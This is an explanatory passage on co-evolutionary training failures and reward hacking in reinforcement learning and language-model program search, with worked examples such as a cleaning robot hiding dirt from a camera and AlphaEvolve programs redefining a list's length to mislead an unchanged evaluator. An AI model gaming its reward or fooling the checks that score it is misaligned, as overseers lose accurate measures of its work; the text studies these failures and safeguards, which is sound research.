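They also warn that, outside simulation, the method could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in the evaluation or reduce human oversight. They call for sandboxing, restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to stop the system and undo its changes. Evaluation and approval require someone to decide which behaviours are acceptable. A person could watch every policy in a library of 15, but a search that kept producing new rewards would soon need some automatic measure of what people want.

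## How does the race between task-setter and learner break down?

In most of these methods, whether a goal is worth keeping depends on what the agents can currently do, and what the agents can do depends on the goals they have practised. This mutual adaptation between two populations or processes is called *co-evolution*. Its main attraction is that tasks can get harder as the agents improve, without anyone planning it. Nolfi and Pagliuca point out that agents with conflicting goals keep changing each other's conditions, which generates a lot of varied training data and sometimes a convenient curriculum.

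Hillis had an early success with this in 1990. He was evolving sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order, and got poor results until he also evolved the lists used to test them. According to Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, the best network then needed only one comparison more than the best one known. But such a race can also break down, in at least four ways:

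| Breakdown | What happens | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | tasks become so hard or so easy that all solvers score the same | scores stop differing, and quality drifts |
| Cycling | each strategy beats the one before, until an old one beats the newest | strategies that had disappeared come back |
| Forgetting | no current task requires an old skill, so the skill decays | new agents lose to opponents their ancestors beat |
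| Mediocre stable state | both sides settle into an undemanding exchange | scores stay level, and neither side improves on an outside test |

### When all the scores are the same

In *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), Cartlidge and Bullock produced disengagement in a very simple game. They evolved two populations of 25 strings, each with 100 digits that all started as zeros. Each string played five random opponents from the other population, scoring one point if it had more ones than its opponent and half a point for a draw. Both populations should therefore evolve towards all ones.

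The researchers gave one population an advantage. When a digit mutated, it became a one with probability 0.75 in that population and 0.5 in the other. The favoured population represents task-setters, which the paper calls parasites, and the other represents solvers, which it calls hosts. The task-setters have the advantage because it is often easier to find a difficult problem than to solve it.

In a typical run, the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175 and again between 250 and 500. The task-setters won every contest, so all the strings within a population had the same score and the same chance of reproducing. Mutation continued, and the strings drifted back to about 75% ones in one population and 50% in the other, the proportions that mutation alone produces. The populations engaged again only when an unlikely mutation closed the gap between them.

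If the solvers are reinforcement-learning agents, they may still learn after disengagement from rewards they collect while attempting the goals, even though the outer search can't rank those goals. If they fail without collecting any reward, as in a sealed maze, the agents stop learning as well.

The remedy that Cartlidge and Bullock tested is *reduced virulence*, named after the harm a parasite does to its host. They stopped giving the most offspring to task-setters that win every contest. Let x be a task-setter's number of wins divided by that of the best current task-setter. Its fitness is

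f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

which is highest when x equals λ, a number the designers choose:

| Wins relative to the best task-setter (x) | Fitness at λ = 1 | at λ = 0.75 | at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

With λ at 0.75, task-setters that occasionally lose have more offspring than those that never do. The contests they lose show which solvers are better, so selection can continue. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated their run but changed λ from 1 to 0.75 at generation 250, the long second period of disengagement didn't happen. With λ at 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both reached a higher level than either would have reached alone.

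The formula is better at preventing a breakdown than at repairing one, because once every task-setter wins every contest, they all have x = 1 and so the same fitness, whatever the value of λ.

Reduced virulence also rewards task-setters for being beatable, so if λ is too low, the two sides stay closely matched but stop improving. The best value changes during a run, and in 2003 Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust it automatically. *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (2011) describes a method that uses machine learning to adjust it. On sorting networks and maze navigation, this method was more efficient than ordinary reduced virulence. Two simpler precautions, using larger populations and having each string play more opponents, also made disengagement less likely, but they require more contests.

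Ficici and Pollack (1998) added a third population. According to Cartlidge, they rewarded task-setters for problems that a "friendly" group of solvers solved and a "hostile" group failed, which discourages problems that nobody can solve. PAIRED later used its antagonist for much the same purpose. Designers must evolve or train the extra solvers, and the method needs tasks that are hard for one group and easy for the other.

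### Winning every contest while getting worse

In rock, paper, scissors, every move beats one other move and loses to another. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, call this *intransitive superiority* and study it with simple games played by numbers. In one such game, each player is a pair of numbers. Two players compare the coordinate on which they are closest, and the higher number wins. Take a = (1, 6), b = (4, 5) and c = (2, 4):

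| Contest | Difference in first number | Difference in second number | Comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3 | 1 | second: 6 > 5 | a |
| b against c | 2 | 1 | second: 5 > 4 | b |
| c against a | 1 | 2 | first: 2 > 1 | c |

Suppose the designers want the total of the two numbers to be as high as possible, but the search selects only on wins and losses. The population begins as copies of b, with a total of 9. A mutation produces a, which beats every b and takes over. Then c appears, beats every a and takes over. Each newcomer won all its contests, yet the total has fallen from 9 to 7 to 6. If b appears again, it beats c, and the cycle can start over.

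The win rate doesn't show this decline because the opponents change along with the players. A perfect record against b isn't comparable to a perfect record against a. Once all the players in a population are identical, they draw every contest and their average score is 50%, whether they are copies of b, a or c.

A fixed test avoids the problem. Suppose every player meets the same two opponents, (3, 2) and (7, 5), and gets one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Player b beats (3, 2) and draws with (7, 5), so it scores 1.5. Player a loses to (3, 2) and beats (7, 5), so it scores 1. Player c loses to both and scores 0. If (3, 2) were the only opponent, a and c would both score 0, and the scores would not show the second half of the decline.

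Choosing test opponents that reveal such differences can be difficult. Hillis could test his best networks on every possible input, but this is rarely feasible. Pollack and colleagues measured their evolved backgammon players against a standard program. Cartlidge warns that designing a good fixed test may be as hard as solving the original problem.

Cartlidge also compares co-evolution to school exams. By 2003, the pass rate for A-levels, the exams that many pupils in England and Wales take at the end of school, had risen for 21 years in a row. This could mean that pupils were getting better or that the exams were getting easier. To find out, he suggests giving the same secret exam to a small group of pupils every year.

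Watson and Pollack found that cycles can also occur in games without intransitive superiority, if players have several separate abilities and their measured performance differs from their performance on an outside standard.

### Keeping old opponents

In the example, c could take over only because the population had forgotten how to deal with it: no copies of b were left to beat it. Forgetting doesn't always lead to a full cycle. Cartlidge imagines two populations of tennis players in which hitting the ball harder keeps winning points. They may eventually hit very hard but lose their agility, accuracy and stamina, so that an ordinary all-round player could beat them.

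The *hall of fame* of Rosin and Belew (1997) stores the best individual from every generation. New individuals have to play a sample of these as well as their current opponents. Suppose b enters the archive before a takes over, and a newcomer's score is the sum of its results against a and the archived b:

- Another copy of a draws with a and beats b, for 1.5 points.
- Player c beats a and loses to b, for 1 point.
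- Player b loses to a and draws with its own copy, for 0.5 points.

With the archive, c no longer takes over, so the cycle stops and the total stays at 7 instead of falling to 6. But b, the best of the three, doesn't return, so the population doesn't recover what it lost at the first step. It improves only if it finds something better against both old opponents, such as (5, 7), which beats a and b.

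Cartlidge reports that the hall of fame improved results in several domains. Its drawbacks grow with the length of the run. After 1,000 generations, an archive with one member per generation is 20 times as large as a current population of 50. If opponents came from both groups in proportion to their size, about 95% of contests would be against old ones. The current opponents would then have little influence, and the search would become ordinary evolution against a nearly fixed test, with the usual risk of getting stuck on a mediocre solution. Floreano and Nolfi limited these drawbacks by using only the best opponents from the last ten generations. Olsson (2001) archived an individual only if it could beat all current and archived opponents.

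Another approach removes a player only if some other player does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. In the three-pair game this keeps a, b and c, because each beats an opponent that the others don't, so b survives even though the archive failed to bring it back into the population. However, the set of survivors can become so large that comparing them takes a lot of computation, and the method provides no way to choose which of them to use in the end.

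Goal GAN's store of earlier goals and Habitats' frozen policies also work as memories, but a Habitats reward still disappears when a more general policy takes over.

To check for forgetting, Cliff and Miller (1995) tested the best individual from each generation against the best opponents from every earlier generation. On a chart of the results, steady progress appears as a smooth gradient and cycling as diagonal bands. A run of 500 generations requires about 125,000 contests. Cartlidge found that the charts can be ambiguous, so he recommends using them with other measures.

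### An exchange that suits both sides

Cartlidge gives an example of a mediocre stable state that can be difficult to escape. Two populations of chess players take turns playing white, and all of them deliberately lose whenever they play black, so each wins half its games. Equal players who try their hardest can also get that score, so it doesn't show that anything is wrong. A player that starts trying to win with black would do better for a while, but its opponents might stop losing on purpose too.

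Cartlidge and Bullock produced a similar state in a matching game. Each task-setter is a string of 100 ones and zeros, and each contest uses either its ones or its zeros, chosen at random. The more ones the string has, the more likely the contest is to use them. The solver wins if its own string matches at least 30 of the chosen digits. A solver made up entirely of ones usually wins contests on ones but always loses those on zeros, while a solver with about half of each can win some of both.

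The researchers compared reduced virulence with *shared fitness*, which divides one point for each opponent among all the individuals that beat it. If ten solvers can all beat the same five opponents, each gets half a point for them. A solver that alone can beat one other opponent gets a full point for that. This rewards unusual skills and keeps the population diverse. These were the typical results:

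| Reward for task-setters | Ordinary fitness | Shared fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Most for winning every contest (λ = 1) | cycling, with occasional disengagement | solvers split into specialists in ones and specialists in zeros |
| Most for half the best win rate (λ = 0.5) | balanced solvers | two kinds of specialist at first, then balanced solvers |

Shared fitness prevented the cycle because the solvers no longer all switched to the same speciality, but it led to a mediocre stable state. As a group, the solvers won about half their contests, while each was helpless against half of the game. Reduced virulence ended this state because it favoured task-setters that won less often than those in the stable state, which weakened the pressure on solvers to specialise.

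The results come from individual runs of toy games, so they show how these breakdowns happen but not how common they are. They also show that diversity does not guarantee engagement. A varied group of solvers can fail every task in a varied set, and random drift during disengagement often makes a population more diverse.

### Language models that set their own problems

Since 2025, researchers have built similar races with language models that write their own training problems. In R-Zero, a *challenger* writes problems and a *solver* answers them, and the two take turns learning. Reinforcement learning trains the challenger instead of evolution, so there is no population of challengers and no mutation. When all attempts earn the same reward, many reinforcement-learning methods make little or no change to the model, whereas an evolving population keeps mutating and gets worse. The race can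 still stall, because a challenger that gets the same reward for every problem can't learn which ones to write.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero to train models on questions about images, gives the challenger's reward as

reward = 1 − 2 · |m − ½|

where m is the probability of the solver's most likely answer. One can estimate m by asking the same question several times. If five out of ten answers agree and no other answer is as common, the reward is 1. If nine agree, it is 0.2, and if all ten agree, it is 0. Like reduced virulence, this rewards the task-setter for problems of intermediate difficulty.

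But the formula measures the solver's consistency, not its accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and in ten attempts the solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice. The challenger gets the full reward. If training then treats the majority answer as correct, the solver may learn to answer 12 nine times out of ten. The reward for this question falls to 0.2, just as it would if the solver had learned the correct answer, even though it now gives that answer less often. As with the three pairs, the decline doesn't show in the scores used in the race, but an independent answer key would reveal it.

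The reward also pushes the challenger towards questions on which the majority answer is less reliable. An answer that gets half the votes is usually less trustworthy than one that gets nine out of ten, so labels may become less accurate as the questions get harder. If a question is ambiguous, with two equally good interpretations, the solver may keep splitting its answers between them, and the challenger keeps getting the maximum reward. This resembles regret stagnation, in which an adversary keeps choosing mazes where the agent can only guess.

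*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, which aims to train models to use tools, raises the different objection that the solver's uncertainty is often an unreliable guide to which questions help with that. A question may confuse the solver even when no tool would help. Uncertainty is also measured one question at a time, so it doesn't show whether a set of questions is varied. A challenger could keep writing the same kind of question as long as the solver remained unsure.

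In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes coding problems and solves them. A program runs code to check whether each problem is valid and each answer correct, so the method doesn't rely on voting on answers. The model is trained to write problems that maximise its own learning progress. The paper reported the best results at the time on coding and mathematics tasks, ahead of models that had trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. Those tasks stay the same when the model's own problems change, so results on them are better evidence of progress than its success rate in training.

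Running the code makes the labels much more reliable, but it doesn't ensure that the problems are varied or useful. A model could write thousands of valid exercises that all require the same skill. The approach also works only for problems whose answers a program can check, which excludes most writing and many practical decisions.

*G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. If the judge changes during training, a rising score may mean that the answers improved or that the judge became more lenient. Researchers can check by saving answers from every round and having people or a fixed judge rate them all by the same standard.

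Tracking three things in each round helps diagnose any of these systems: how many labels an independent check finds correct, how varied the problems are, and how well the solver does on a fixed benchmark. If labels become less accurate, the solver may be learning its own mistakes. If labels stay accurate but the problems become more alike, the solver may be forgetting skills it no longer practises. If neither accuracy nor variety declines but the benchmark score stays flat, the problems may be too easy, too hard, or largely unrelated to what the benchmark tests.

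## How do the agent and the search exploit a flawed measure?

Even when the tasks suit the learner, the agent and the search both maximise numbers that only approximate what the designers want. Raising such a number without doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*, and it can happen at two levels in a two-loop search. The policy may exploit the generated reward, but a sound outer score will usually reveal this. The search may also find a reward whose policy exploits the outer score, and selection then favours that reward.

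### A cleaning robot at both levels

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, discusses a robot that has to clean an office. If its reward counts the messes it cleans up, it may make new ones to clean. If people judge it by a quick glance at the room, it may hide the dirt under a rug. Suppose a search tries three reward functions for this robot, and its outer score is the share of the visible floor that a ceiling camera finds clean at the end of the day. The numbers are made up:

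| Reward function | What the robot learns | Visible floor clean (outer score) | Dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point for each mess cleaned up | tips out its bin and sweeps up the contents again | 40% | 40% |
| A point for each gram in the bin at the end of the day | sweeps the whole office | 80% | 80% |
| A penalty for each patch of dirt in view | pushes most of the dirt under the rug | 95% | 30% |

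The first robot exploits its reward. It earns many points, but the camera shows a dirty floor, so the search drops this reward without anyone having to work out what went wrong.

The third robot does exactly what it is rewarded for, and its reward agrees well with the outer score. The fault lies in the camera, which can't see dirt under the rug. The search keeps this reward and varies it, so the next generation may hide dirt even faster. If the search had tried only the first two rewards, it would have picked the second, and the camera would have looked like a good measure. A larger search is more likely to find a reward that leads the robot to hide dirt under the rug.

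AutoRL's path-following search had an opening of this second kind, because it could adjust the distance that also defined its outer score.

Evolutionary search has a long history of such exploits. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving forward, in an attempt to evolve walking. According to Lehman, the first attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over or somersaulting. Experimenters usually patch the score and rerun the search, but the patch may open a new loophole. They rarely publish the failed versions, so published results probably understate how common the problem is.

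### Walking in circles

The simplest way to exploit a reward is to collect the same bonus repeatedly. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to keep touching it instead of trying to win.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so fifty steps added up to 1 point, about as much as the reward for reaching the goal in these worlds. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

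An obvious repair is to pay only for steps that bring the agent closer to the goal, but the agent can still step back for free and then earn the bonus again. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculated what this is worth on a 9 by 9 grid. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns about 0.118 each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever is worth

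0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. They trained 20 agents with this kind of bonus, and none learned the task.

### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that the agent can't build up by revisiting the same states. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves to a new state, it gains the difference in potential if the new state's is higher and loses it if lower.

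Take four squares in a block, A, B, C and D, with potentials 3, 4, 5 and 4. Without discounting, one lap around the block gives these bonuses:

| Move | Potential | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 to 4 | +1 | +1 |
| B to C | 4 to 5 | +1 | +1 |
| C to D | 5 to 4 | 0 | −1 |
| D to A | 4 to 3 | 0 | −1 |
| **Whole lap** | | **+2** | **0** |

The lap always comes to zero, whatever the potentials are, because the agent ends where it started.

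With a discount factor γ, the bonus for moving from s to s′ becomes

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If one adds up these bonuses over an episode of T steps, discounting each in the usual way, the potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T₋₁ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every route from a given starting point, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. If a time limit cuts the episode short, the first term remains, but it is small after many steps. In the 9 by 9 grid, with its limit of 324 steps, that term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

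With discounting, the rewards over a lap no longer sum to exactly zero, and at γ = 0.99 the agent loses about 0.12 on the lap from A. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still earn positive reward. The guarantee is only that no policy can raise its total return by looping.

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus of another form may be harmless in a particular environment, but it isn't safe in all of them.

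### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers the best policy but not what the agent does while it learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on a grid where a line of lava with one gap separates the agent from the goal. Stepping into the lava ends the episode. They compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles.

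Agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents with no bonus. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, and early in training more than twice as many of its agents' episodes ended in lava. This can happen because the potential is negative everywhere except in final states, where it has to be zero, and lava is a final state. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earns a bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. An untrained agent has not yet learned that dying is never the best policy. An episode gets the same total bonus whether it ends in lava or at the goal, and only reaching the goal also earns the reward for the goal.

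In another grid, some agents with the shortest-path potential and a narrow view got stuck in loops and never learned the task. A negative potential gives a small bonus for standing still, so the researchers shifted it to penalize standing still. The loops remained, so this bonus can't be the whole cause.

### What the restriction costs an evolved reward

A search could evolve the potential instead of the whole reward. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model generates only the potential, so even a wrong potential leaves the best policies unchanged. This also holds if the potential changes during training, so the search could keep revising it.

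But limiting the search to potential-based bonuses gives up part of what made evolved rewards useful. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential built into its estimates of how good each action is. So the search can give the agent a head start but not a different goal. On the hungry agent's grid, a potential that is higher when the agent isn't thirsty would give a bonus as soon as the agent drinks and take it back when thirst returns. An unrestricted reward can make Sorg's short-lived agents earn more of their own reward by eating worms than by catching fish, which potential-based bonuses can't do.

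Evolving an arbitrary reward and then converting it doesn't get around the restriction. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers proposed such a conversion in 2015, but others later showed that it can change which policy is best. The second group suggested shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training, as with the exploration bonus in the maze.

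Potential-based shaping also needs a sound basic reward to add the bonuses to. If the cleaning robot's basic reward came from the ceiling camera, the best policy would include sweeping dirt under the rug, with or without the bonuses. When the outer score is people's judgement, as in *REvolve*, the agent may have no basic reward.

### Can a program spot a farmed reward?

Most language-model searches let the model write any reward, so they have no such guarantee, and their results have to be checked for reward farming. Wang and colleagues' program raises a warning if, after a short training run, the agent's average reward is above 0.5 but its success rate is below 20%. The language model receives the warning and revises its reward, up to three times.

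This process worked well on some tasks with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In the world with the key and door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards, 58.3% with the model's first attempt and 97.6% after revision. In a small room with lava, however, agents did worse with any of the generated rewards than with none, succeeding 64.4% of the time without them and 54.4% with the revised ones.

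It is unclear how much the warnings contributed. The prompt also listed common mistakes. When the researchers removed the warnings but kept this list, agents in the key-and-door world still succeeded 87.6% of the time, and the difference from the 97.6% achieved with the warnings could be due to chance.

The test also gave false alarms. In a harder task with a key in a corridor, turning the test off raised success from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs each. An agent that has learned half of a task can earn a lot of reward without succeeding, and the model may then remove the reward that got it that far. On running and hopping robots, the warning came up every time because these tasks don't define success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while the average reward was around 2,000. The model then removed useful parts of its rewards. Replacing the test with one that checks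 whether returns are falling or have stalled stopped the false alarms but didn't reliably improve the robots' performance.

Selection is a simpler way to deal with rewards that agents can farm. When the researchers had the model write three rewards and kept the one that did best in a short run, agents succeeded 92.3% of the time in the key-and-door world. In another comparison, a small evolutionary search with two candidates and two revisions reached 98.4%, against 94.6% for revision with warnings, with the same number of training episodes and model calls. Chance could explain the gap in either comparison. Selection works without a diagnosis of what went wrong, because a reward that sends agents in circles produces a low success rate and is discarded. This requires a trustworthy measure of success, which the grid worlds provide.

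### Selecting the luckiest candidate

Even with a sound outer score, the winner of a search usually looks better than it is, because an agent's score depends partly on its reward and partly on the luck of its random seed.

Suppose 16 rewards are equally good, and agents trained on any of them succeed 60% of the time on average. Suppose also that luck shifts each measured success rate independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 16 results is then on average 1.77 standard deviations above the true rate, so the winner appears to succeed about 78% of the time. With 100 candidates, the excess is 2.51 standard deviations, and the winner appears to succeed about 85% of the time. The best score rises as the search tries more candidates, even though the rewards are no better.

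The remedy is to train new agents on the winning reward with fresh random seeds. Their results fall back to 60% on average. Retesting the same trained agent isn't enough, because it corrects for luck in testing but not in training. The new results must also replace the old score, because if the search keeps each candidate's best score, a reward that scored well by luck can keep its place for many generations.

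When the rewards do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If luck and true quality vary equally, about half of the lead disappears on retesting. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much this balance depends on the task. They trained agents on five generated rewards with each of five seeds, and estimated how much of the variation in results came from the choice of reward:

| Task | Variation due to the reward |
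|---|---|
| Key and door | 96% |
| Key in a corridor | 50% |
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 19% |
| One-legged hopping | 7% |

These estimates are rough, and for the last three tasks the uncertainty range goes down to zero. But they suggest that one run per reward is enough to choose between rewards for the key-and-door world, while for the hopping robot it would mostly favor rewards that happened to get a lucky run.

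The Pong study provides a real example with two rewards for cooperating that did equally well on average. When the search ended, after 8 million training steps, play lasted 253 steps per point with the reward that also gave credit for scoring and 181 with the other, so the first ranked higher. A million steps later, the figures were 223 and 229. Muszyński and colleagues note that it isn't obvious when to stop training to get an agent's best performance.

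Retesting every candidate several times takes a lot of compute, so a search can screen all of them once and retest only the leaders. For example, testing each of three finalists on five fresh seeds would add 15 training runs to a search of 80. Averaging over five seeds cuts the standard deviation of a score from 10 points to about 4.5. The best of three equally good finalists would still score almost 4 points too high on average, so researchers should take their published result from a new set of seeds.

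Fresh seeds expose luck but not a loophole. The robot with the rug would get about 95% from the camera every time.

### Does the best reward depend on the agent?

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *RHYVE* that the ranking of rewards can depend on how capable the agent already is, whereas a retest also assumes that each reward has a fixed value. They made three copies of a partly trained agent, briefly trained each on a different reward, and compared them by the same measure. Because the copies shared the same earlier training, an unlucky start couldn't make one reward look worse than the others.

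In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, the ranking of the rewards was unstable early in training or favoured a reward that gives frequent feedback. Later, a reward closer to the task itself consistently ranked first. An agent early in training rarely reaches the situations where the rewards differ, so its results are little help in comparing the rewards.

This suggests starting with one reward and switching to the other. These are averages over eight seeds, on a measure of success:

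| Training | Highest score during training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Later reward throughout, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up on the early reward, then switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long, then switch | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The extra training in the second row equals the amount used by the comparisons between copies. It closed most of the gap in the highest score but did not improve the final score. The highest score also partly reflects luck, since it is the best of many noisy measurements. The final scores are better evidence for switching, though even with the best schedule, agents lost much of their success by the end of training.

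Wu and colleagues chose the schedule on some seeds and tested it on five others to check that they hadn't picked a lucky one, the same precaution as retesting a reward. Its highest score on those five seeds was 0.394. Other methods kept switching to whichever reward ranked highest at the time, though the ranking was unreliable. Their highest scores were only between 0.051 and 0.113, which was worse than not switching at all.

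The results don't support using one schedule for every set of rewards. With one set written by a language model, the short warm-up raised the highest score from 0.211 to 0.639. With another, the score rose only from 0.145 to 0.207, and the schedule chosen in advance used a single reward throughout. The paper reports that schedule's score on new seeds as 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another. Every method reached the top score on a simpler balancing task and failed on a stacking task, so neither task showed which method was better.

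An agent's capability probably also affects which loopholes it can exploit, although Wu and colleagues didn't test this. An agent that can't yet push dirt around won't discover that it can hide the dirt under a rug. If a search tests rewards with short training runs and the designers then train the final agent for much longer, that agent may exploit a loophole that none of the tested agents could reach.

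### An evaluator that the search can't edit

Programs written by a language model can also exploit a flawed measure, because code can interfere with the code that scores it. The best recent evidence comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to evolve computer programs. Users supply a starting program and an evaluation function that the system can't modify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months.

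Reward hacking was a frequent failure. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The evaluation function was unchanged, but the list it received had a misleading length. Before each experiment started, a critique agent in the interface checked it for known loopholes. The agent caught many common ones, but new hacks still often appeared during the search. The study draws on interviews, messages and usage logs and doesn't count the hacks, so it doesn't measure how much the critique agent reduced them.

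Some loopholes came from attempts to help the search. In one conversation, a mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. Scoring only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance, so the team discussed giving credit for cutting most of the edges. The mathematician warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. They settled on a large penalty for each missed edge, which guides the search but still favours complete solutions.

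To find problems, the mathematicians looked at the objects the programs had constructed, such as sets of points, and at pictures of them. Reading the programs, which could be more than 1,000 lines long, seldom revealed any. The mathematicians also added second measures, such as the best score among solutions that broke no rules. When the score rose by tiny amounts, they checked whether the gains were larger than rounding errors or chance would produce.

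AlphaEvolve scores each program directly instead of using it to train an agent. A reward program normally affects the outer score only through the agent it trains, so a trick with the length of a list would help it only if its code ran in the same process as the evaluator, which designers can prevent. A reward search also has fewer chances to find a loophole, because it tests perhaps a hundred programs, while an AlphaEvolve run can generate tens of thousands. Even so, in a reward search too, protecting the evaluator from changes doesn't protect it from misleading inputs. The camera in the office, for example, can receive misleading input even though it works as designed and nobody has tampered with it. A check before the search starts can also find only the loopholes that somebody has thought of.

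### What each safeguard can detect

| Safeguard | Policy farms its reward | Search exploits the outer score | Lucky winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outer score, fresh seeds | yes, if the score is sound | no | yes |
| Different measure, kept out of selection | yes | yes, unless it has the same flaw | only with fresh seeds |
| People watch the agent | often | yes, if the exploit is visible | rarely |
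| Several outer scores in selection | yes, if one is sound | only if their flaws differ | partly |
| Potential-based bonuses only | prevents loops from paying | no | no |

The second row is the most useful against an exploited outer score, but the new measure has to be of a different kind. Testing the cleaning robot in ten new offices with the same camera would find nothing wrong if all ten had rugs. Weighing the dirt in its bin would reveal the problem. This works only while the search can't respond to the new measure. If designers discard every reward that fails the weighing and search again until one passes, the weight becomes part of the outer score, and the search may produce a robot that tips soil out of the plant pots and sweeps it up.

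Using both measures in selection from the start makes cheating harder, since the robot would have to fool both the camera and the scales. If the two results are averaged, a very high result on one can make up for a poor result on the other. Requiring a minimum on each avoids this, much like the mathematicians' rule of counting only solutions without violations. A second camera would add little, because it couldn't see under the rug either.

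People can quickly notice faults that nobody thought to measure, such as an agent walking in circles or a creature that moves by falling over. But they see only what the video shows, and if their judgements also drive the selection, the search will favour whatever looks good to them, including a tidy rug with dirt underneath. According to Lehman, the underlying difficulty is that the accurate test (someone checking the carpet before and after) takes too much effort to run on every candidate, and the easiest tests to run are also the easiest to fool. A reasonable compromise is to let an easy test drive the search and save the accurate one for the few finalists.

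## What happens when an agent leaves the settings in which its goals were selected?

An agent can exploit no loophole, do what its designers want in every environment that the search used, and still fail in the next one. Suppose designers evolve a reward for the cleaning robot in offices, train the robot there, and then send it to a warehouse. At least three different faults could make it clean badly:

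| Fault | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| Overfitted reward | The evolved reward includes points for time spent near desks, which helped robots find dirt in offices. The warehouse has one desk, and the robot stays next to it. |
| Shifted curriculum | The robot practised on far more slippery floors than really exist. It can't see whether a floor is slippery, so it crawls everywhere. |
| Learned proxy | The reward counts only dirt removed, but in the offices the dirt was always near desks. The robot learned to go to desks, and it drives past dirt in the open. |

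To narrow down the cause, the designers could train a new robot in the warehouse on the same reward. If the reward is at fault, the new robot will also end up beside the desk, because the reward gives points there. If the reward is sound and the old robot had practised on too many slippery floors or learned to look for desks, the new robot should clean well. Crawling is a reasonable response to something the robot can't see, but missing information doesn't explain why a robot would ignore dirt in the open.

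### Rewards that fit only the environments sampled

Singh, Lewis and Barto define the optimal reward as the one that performs best on average over a given range of environments, so it is not guaranteed to work well in any other environment. In a world where agents can eat while thirsty, the thirst penalty that helped the hungry agent would send it on needless trips to the water. A search also scores candidate rewards on a limited sample of environments, so the winning reward may suit accidental features of that sample.

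Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* by selecting rewards on environments where the agent never trains. Their method, GERS, uses a small training set and a larger validation set of environments that differ in their physics. The agent learns from every step in the training environments, but the designers see only its total reward in the validation environments. This restriction can arise in practice. For example, an agent that looks for security holes might train in an open test network, while a client runs it on a private copy of a real network and reports only a final score.

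GERS runs the usual two loops in different environments. The inner loop trains a policy on a candidate reward in the training environments, and the outer loop scores that candidate by the average total of the original reward that the policy receives in the validation environments.

The search begins with a policy trained on the original reward. In each generation, CMA-ES, which also tuned AutoRL's navigation rewards, proposes several new rewards. A copy of the current policy trains briefly on each, and the copy with the best validation score starts the next generation. On simulated robots, agents trained in the ordinary way did much worse in new test environments than in training, while GERS agents did about equally well in both. The GERS agents also roughly matched agents trained directly on both the training and test environments.

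The rewards may not explain all of the improvement in generalisation, because keeping the copy with the best validation score favours policies that generalise even if every copy trains on the same reward. Comparing GERS with a search that selects copies in the same way but leaves the original reward unchanged would isolate the effect of the rewards. A validation set also protects only against the differences from training that it contains.

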